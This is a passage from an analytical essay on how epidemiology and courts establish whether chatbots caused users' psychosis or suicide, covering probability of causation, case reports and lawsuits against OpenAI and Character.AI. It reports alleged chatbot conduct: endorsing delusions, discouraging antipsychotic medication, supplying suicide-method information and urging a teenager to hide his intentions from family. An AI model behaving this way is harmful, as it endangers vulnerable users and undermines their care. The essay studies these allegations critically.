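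All of these formulas give a net figure, meaning cases caused minus cases prevented. Chatbots could well prevent some cases, for example by persuading a user with early symptoms to see a doctor. Suppose chatbots cause 20 cases and prevent 20 others among 100,000 heavy users with a background rate of 50 cases a year. The group still has 50 cases, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero, even though 20 of the 50 people who fell ill would have stayed well without a chatbot.

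Similarly, a relative risk of 1.2 could mean that chatbots caused 10 cases and prevented none, or that they caused 30 and prevented 20. Even a perfect randomised trial that only counted episodes could not distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot.

Researchers can learn more if harm and benefit fall on different kinds of people. If chatbots mainly harmed people who had been psychotic before and mainly helped people who hadn't, a trial that reported the two groups separately would show that chatbots increased episodes in the first group and reduced them in the second. But researchers can only divide people by characteristics they have measured.

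A net effect of zero would reassure a government deciding whether to ban chatbots, but it should not satisfy a developer, who can change the product. A version that sent just as many people to doctors but no longer endorsed delusions might still prevent 20 cases without causing the other 20, leaving 30 cases instead of 50.

### From a group to one person

Suppose Daniel was one of the 60 heavy users in the invented city who became ill, and chatbots caused 10 of those 60 cases. If we know nothing else about him, the probability that a chatbot caused his illness is 10 / 60, or 17%. Epidemiologists call this the probability of causation, and it is the attributable fraction among the exposed applied to one person. It is 33% for a relative risk of 1.5, 50% for a relative risk of 2, and 67% for a relative risk of 3.

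The calculation depends on four assumptions:

1. The relative risk reflects only the effect of chatbots. If selection or reverse causation has inflated it, the probability is too high.
2. The person resembles the people in the study. A relative risk for all heavy users may be badly wrong for someone who spent his nights discussing a conspiracy with GPT-4o.
3. Chatbots prevent no cases. If they caused 30 of the 60 cases and prevented 20 others, the probability would be 50%, although the relative risk would still be 1.2.
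4. Chatbots play no part in illnesses that would have occurred anyway, for example by bringing them forward.

In *Conceptual problems in the definition and interpretation of attributable fractions* (1988), Sander Greenland and James Robins examined the last assumption. They distinguished the excess fraction from the aetiologic fraction. The excess fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred during the study period without the exposure, and the aetiologic fraction is the share in which the exposure contributed to the illness. Researchers can estimate the excess fraction from incidence, but they can't work out the aetiologic fraction without knowing how the exposure causes the illness.

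The two can differ greatly. In the earlier group in which heavy use brought every onset forward by six months, the first year's relative risk of 1.5 gives a probability of 33%, but heavy use had hastened the illness of all 75 people who fell ill that year. The formula gives zero for the second year, although that year's 50 patients also fell ill six months early.

If the third or fourth assumption fails, the true probability is higher than the formula gives. So if a study has dealt with confounding and reverse causation, (RR − 1) / RR is the minimum probability for the average patient in the study, and the true figure could be as high as 100%.

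A case from London may be an example of hastening. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who developed mania with delusions and hallucinations after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She became depressed about two months later, and her doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She had a family history of mood disorder and earlier depressive symptoms, so she might eventually have developed it without a chatbot. But she recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to the chatbot. If the lost sleep caused her mania to start at 13 instead of, say, 17, a count of how many people ever develop bipolar disorder would miss that harm. She also had a probable viral infection, drank energy drinks, and faced pressure at school and romantic rejections, any of which could have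 contributed to the timing.

### How earlier illness changes the probability

Earlier illness can make it less likely that a chatbot was to blame, as people often assume, but this depends on how the illness and chatbot use combine to affect risk. Suppose that heavy use adds 10 cases per 100,000 to a background rate of 50 per 100,000 in most people, and that one person's earlier illness gives them a background rate of 1,000 per 100,000.

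| Effect of heavy use on people with this history | Risk per 100,000 with heavy use | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 cases, as in other people | 1,010 | 1% |
| Multiplies the risk by 1.2, as in other people | 1,200 | 17% |
| Doubles the risk | 2,000 | 50% |

In the first row, earlier illness makes the chatbot an unlikely cause. In the second it makes no difference, and in the third it makes the chatbot a more likely cause than it would be in a healthy person. We should expect the third row if clinicians are right that chatbots mainly harm vulnerable people. A psychiatric history therefore can't count as evidence for or against the chatbot being the cause until somebody has measured the relative risk among people who have one.

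Other details can change the probability too. For example, the chatbot might have been the first to propose the central idea of the delusion in eight of the 10 cases it caused, and in 10 of the other 50. The probability of causation among those 18 people would then be 8 / 18, or 44%, instead of 17%. Nobody knows the real proportions, so anyone who reads a striking log has to judge informally how strongly it suggests causation. They will probably overestimate this if they forget how many people with ordinary psychotic illness would have similar logs.

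### When symptoms stop and return

Doctors who suspect a drug of causing a reaction often stop the drug to see whether the patient improves. Drug-safety specialists call this dechallenge. If the patient later takes the drug again (rechallenge) and the reaction returns, the case against the drug is much stronger, because the timing would have to match by chance more than once. The method works best when the reaction comes and goes quickly but would not do so by itself, and when nothing else changes at the same time.

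The 26-year-old woman who looked for an AI version of her dead brother seems to fit this pattern, although Pierre and colleagues' account shows that much else changed too. Her delusions appeared while she was immersed in ChatGPT, resolved in hospital, and returned three months later, when she was again having long conversations with it.

| | First episode | Recovery in hospital | Second episode |
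|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Immersive use of GPT-4o | Apparently none | Extensive use, now of GPT-5 |
| Sleep | A "36-hour sleep deficit", then another sleepless night | A sedative when she needed it | Little sleep because of air travel |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
| Antidepressant | Taking it | Tapered | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Taking it | Stopped |

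Every row follows the same course, so a harmful chatbot explains the case no better than a reaction to stimulants, sleeplessness, or an illness that returns without medication. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs after she left hospital. Stimulants and antidepressants can both trigger mania in susceptible people, and manic psychosis was one of the two diagnoses Pierre and colleagues thought most likely.

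The two episodes also differ in what the chatbot wrote. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that ChatGPT helped her first delusions form. Before the second episode, she found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. This makes it somewhat more likely that she could have become psychotic the first time without a chatbot agreeing with her, though a first episode may also make a second one easier to trigger.

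Even the first episode may have begun before ChatGPT encouraged her. She was already short of sleep when she asked about a digital version of her brother that she was "supposed to find", and that phrase could reflect an early delusion as easily as grief.

Her relapse would have been much more informative if she had been sleeping normally on unchanged medication and had become ill again only after returning to ChatGPT. Doctors can't ethically ask a recovered patient to go back to a chatbot as a test. But many patients will go back anyway, and clinics could record when they do, along with their sleep and medication. If patients on steady treatment relapsed more often after resuming heavy use than similar patients who stayed away, that would be better evidence than any single case, as long as they hadn't resumed because of early symptoms.

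It is also hard to tell whether restricting ChatGPT helped the patient Shah and Morrin describe, who fell ill after taking psilocybin and other drugs. Staff restricted his use of it, but he also stopped taking drugs, started sleeping again and began taking an antipsychotic, olanzapine. He later stopped the olanzapine against advice and continued to improve, so medication can't explain the last part of his recovery, but abstinence, therapy and time still could.

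It is easier to support the narrower claim that ChatGPT's advice led him to refuse olanzapine in the emergency department. The transcript shows that ChatGPT had discouraged him from taking it, and he refused it soon afterwards, citing advice from a chatbot. But he refused the drug again weeks later, after staff had restricted his chatbot use, so he might have refused it the first time without any advice.

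### General and specific causation in court

When someone blames a product for an illness, American courts usually ask separately whether the product can cause that kind of harm (general causation) and whether it caused this plaintiff's harm (specific causation). Cohort studies and randomized trials mainly address general causation, while medical records and chat logs mainly address specific causation.

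A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Some courts have therefore looked for a relative risk above 2, where (RR − 1) / RR exceeds 50%. Applied mechanically, this rule produces odd results. With a relative risk of 1.2, all 60 patients in the invented city would lose, although chatbots had made ten of them ill. With a relative risk of 2.2, all of the patients would win, although about 45% of them might have fallen ill anyway. As Greenland and Robins argued, a relative risk below 2 also does not establish that the probability of causation is below 50%. California courts generally ask whether the product was a substantial factor in the harm, and it does not have to be the only cause.

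In February 2026, the Superior Court of California coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them (*Order Re*, 2026). The order did not decide whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone. Lawyers for most of the original plaintiffs had written in a supporting memorandum that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users" and can worsen existing illness. Both are claims of general causation, and the memorandum offers little evidence for either. The first study it cites after the claim about psychosis is a pilot study of chatbots meant to ease the psychological burden on young cancer patients. A request to coordinate cases does not have to prove causation, but a trial will require much better evidence.

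The number of lawsuits doesn't measure how often harm occurs, because lawyers select clients who already believe that ChatGPT harmed them. The memorandum covers eight cases, all of which allege harm from GPT-4o in or after April 2025. Even eighty similar cases wouldn't establish the incidence, and neither do the accounts that the Human Line Project collected.

Plaintiffs who allege a design defect also have to show that the design caused the harm. A man who became deluded while using ChatGPT would not meet this requirement if a less sycophantic version would have had the same effect on him. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes, as a possible defence, that developers often cannot trace a particular output to any specific piece of programming. Trials that randomly assign people to more and less sycophantic chatbots would help to answer this defence, because they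 test the effect of the design without having to explain each reply.

### The dispute over Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, written for his parents, alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and started confiding in it late that autumn. It also alleges that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, while messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

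The figures are weaker evidence than they first appear because, if "a few dozen" means about 30, his total use also increased tenfold and the share of it that concerned self-harm barely changed. The rise fits the parents' account that ChatGPT drew him into a deeper crisis, but it also fits reverse causation, in which a worsening crisis led him to write more. The complaint attributes the increase to OpenAI's alleged removal of suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. One person's use isn't enough to test that explanation, but OpenAI's records could show whether conversations about self-harm became longer among users in general after that date.

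OpenAI argued in its November 2025 answer to the suit that his full chat history "shows that his death, while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company cited his statements to the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Carrier Management (2025).

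If OpenAI's account of his history is right, ChatGPT did not give him his first suicidal thoughts, but it could still have led him to act on them, or to act sooner. Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, and he had apparently lived with his for years. But his history also means that his risk was well above average without ChatGPT, and a death at 16 after years of such thoughts would not be extraordinary. As with psychosis, the answer depends on how much chatbots change the risk for people with this history, which nobody has measured.

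Earlier suicidal thoughts matter even less to two of the complaint's other allegations. One is that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, which could make an attempt more lethal whatever had led to it. The other is that when he wanted his family to find a sign of his intentions and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it from them. If that reply kept a parent from stepping in, it contributed to his death no matter how long he had been suicidal. The logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether he would otherwise have left the sign or whether anyone would have noticed it in time.

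The 100 referrals are relevant because they may have delayed an attempt. They don't make the other replies harmless, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in the next. The useful comparison is with a safer version of the same product, possibly the earlier ChatGPT, which the complaint alleges refused outright to discuss self-harm until OpenAI changed its instructions in May 2024. It is uncertain whether refusal would have been safer for him, because he might have turned to his family, another chatbot or nobody.

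OpenAI also argued that he broke its rules by using ChatGPT without parental permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safety measures, according to Gizmodo. These alleged violations may affect who bears responsibility, but they have little to do with whether the replies contributed to his death.

Selective reporting can occur even within one person's chat history, and each side accuses the other of leaving out something important. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted "selective portions of his chats". OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 it said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Independent psychiatrists could read the whole history in order and mark when the user's risk seemed to rise or fall, without knowing which passages either side relied on.

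### Rulings so far and newer cases

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot caused a user's psychosis or suicide. The existing rulings concern whether cases may proceed. In the case of Sewell Setzer, a teenager who died by suicide after using Character.AI, Judge Anne Conway wrote that the harmful interactions "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so her statement is not a finding about causation.

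Another ruling concerned Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the case because of a separate suit in California state court. The judge refused in April 2026 because the state case would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not rule that ChatGPT had caused either death. A court that decides causation may have to consider the deaths separately, since evidence that a delusion led to the killing would not by itself explain the suicide.

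More cases followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in two days. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety while its products were harmful. That charge may depend more on what ChatGPT can do to users in general than on what made any one person ill. Four of the private suits will probably join the coordinated cases in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

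Some plaintiffs do not claim that they were well before they used a chatbot. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, and that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. OpenAI could not defeat this claim just by proving that he was already ill. He would have to show that the episode was worse than it would have been without ChatGPT's replies. The obvious comparison would be with any episodes he had before he used ChatGPT.
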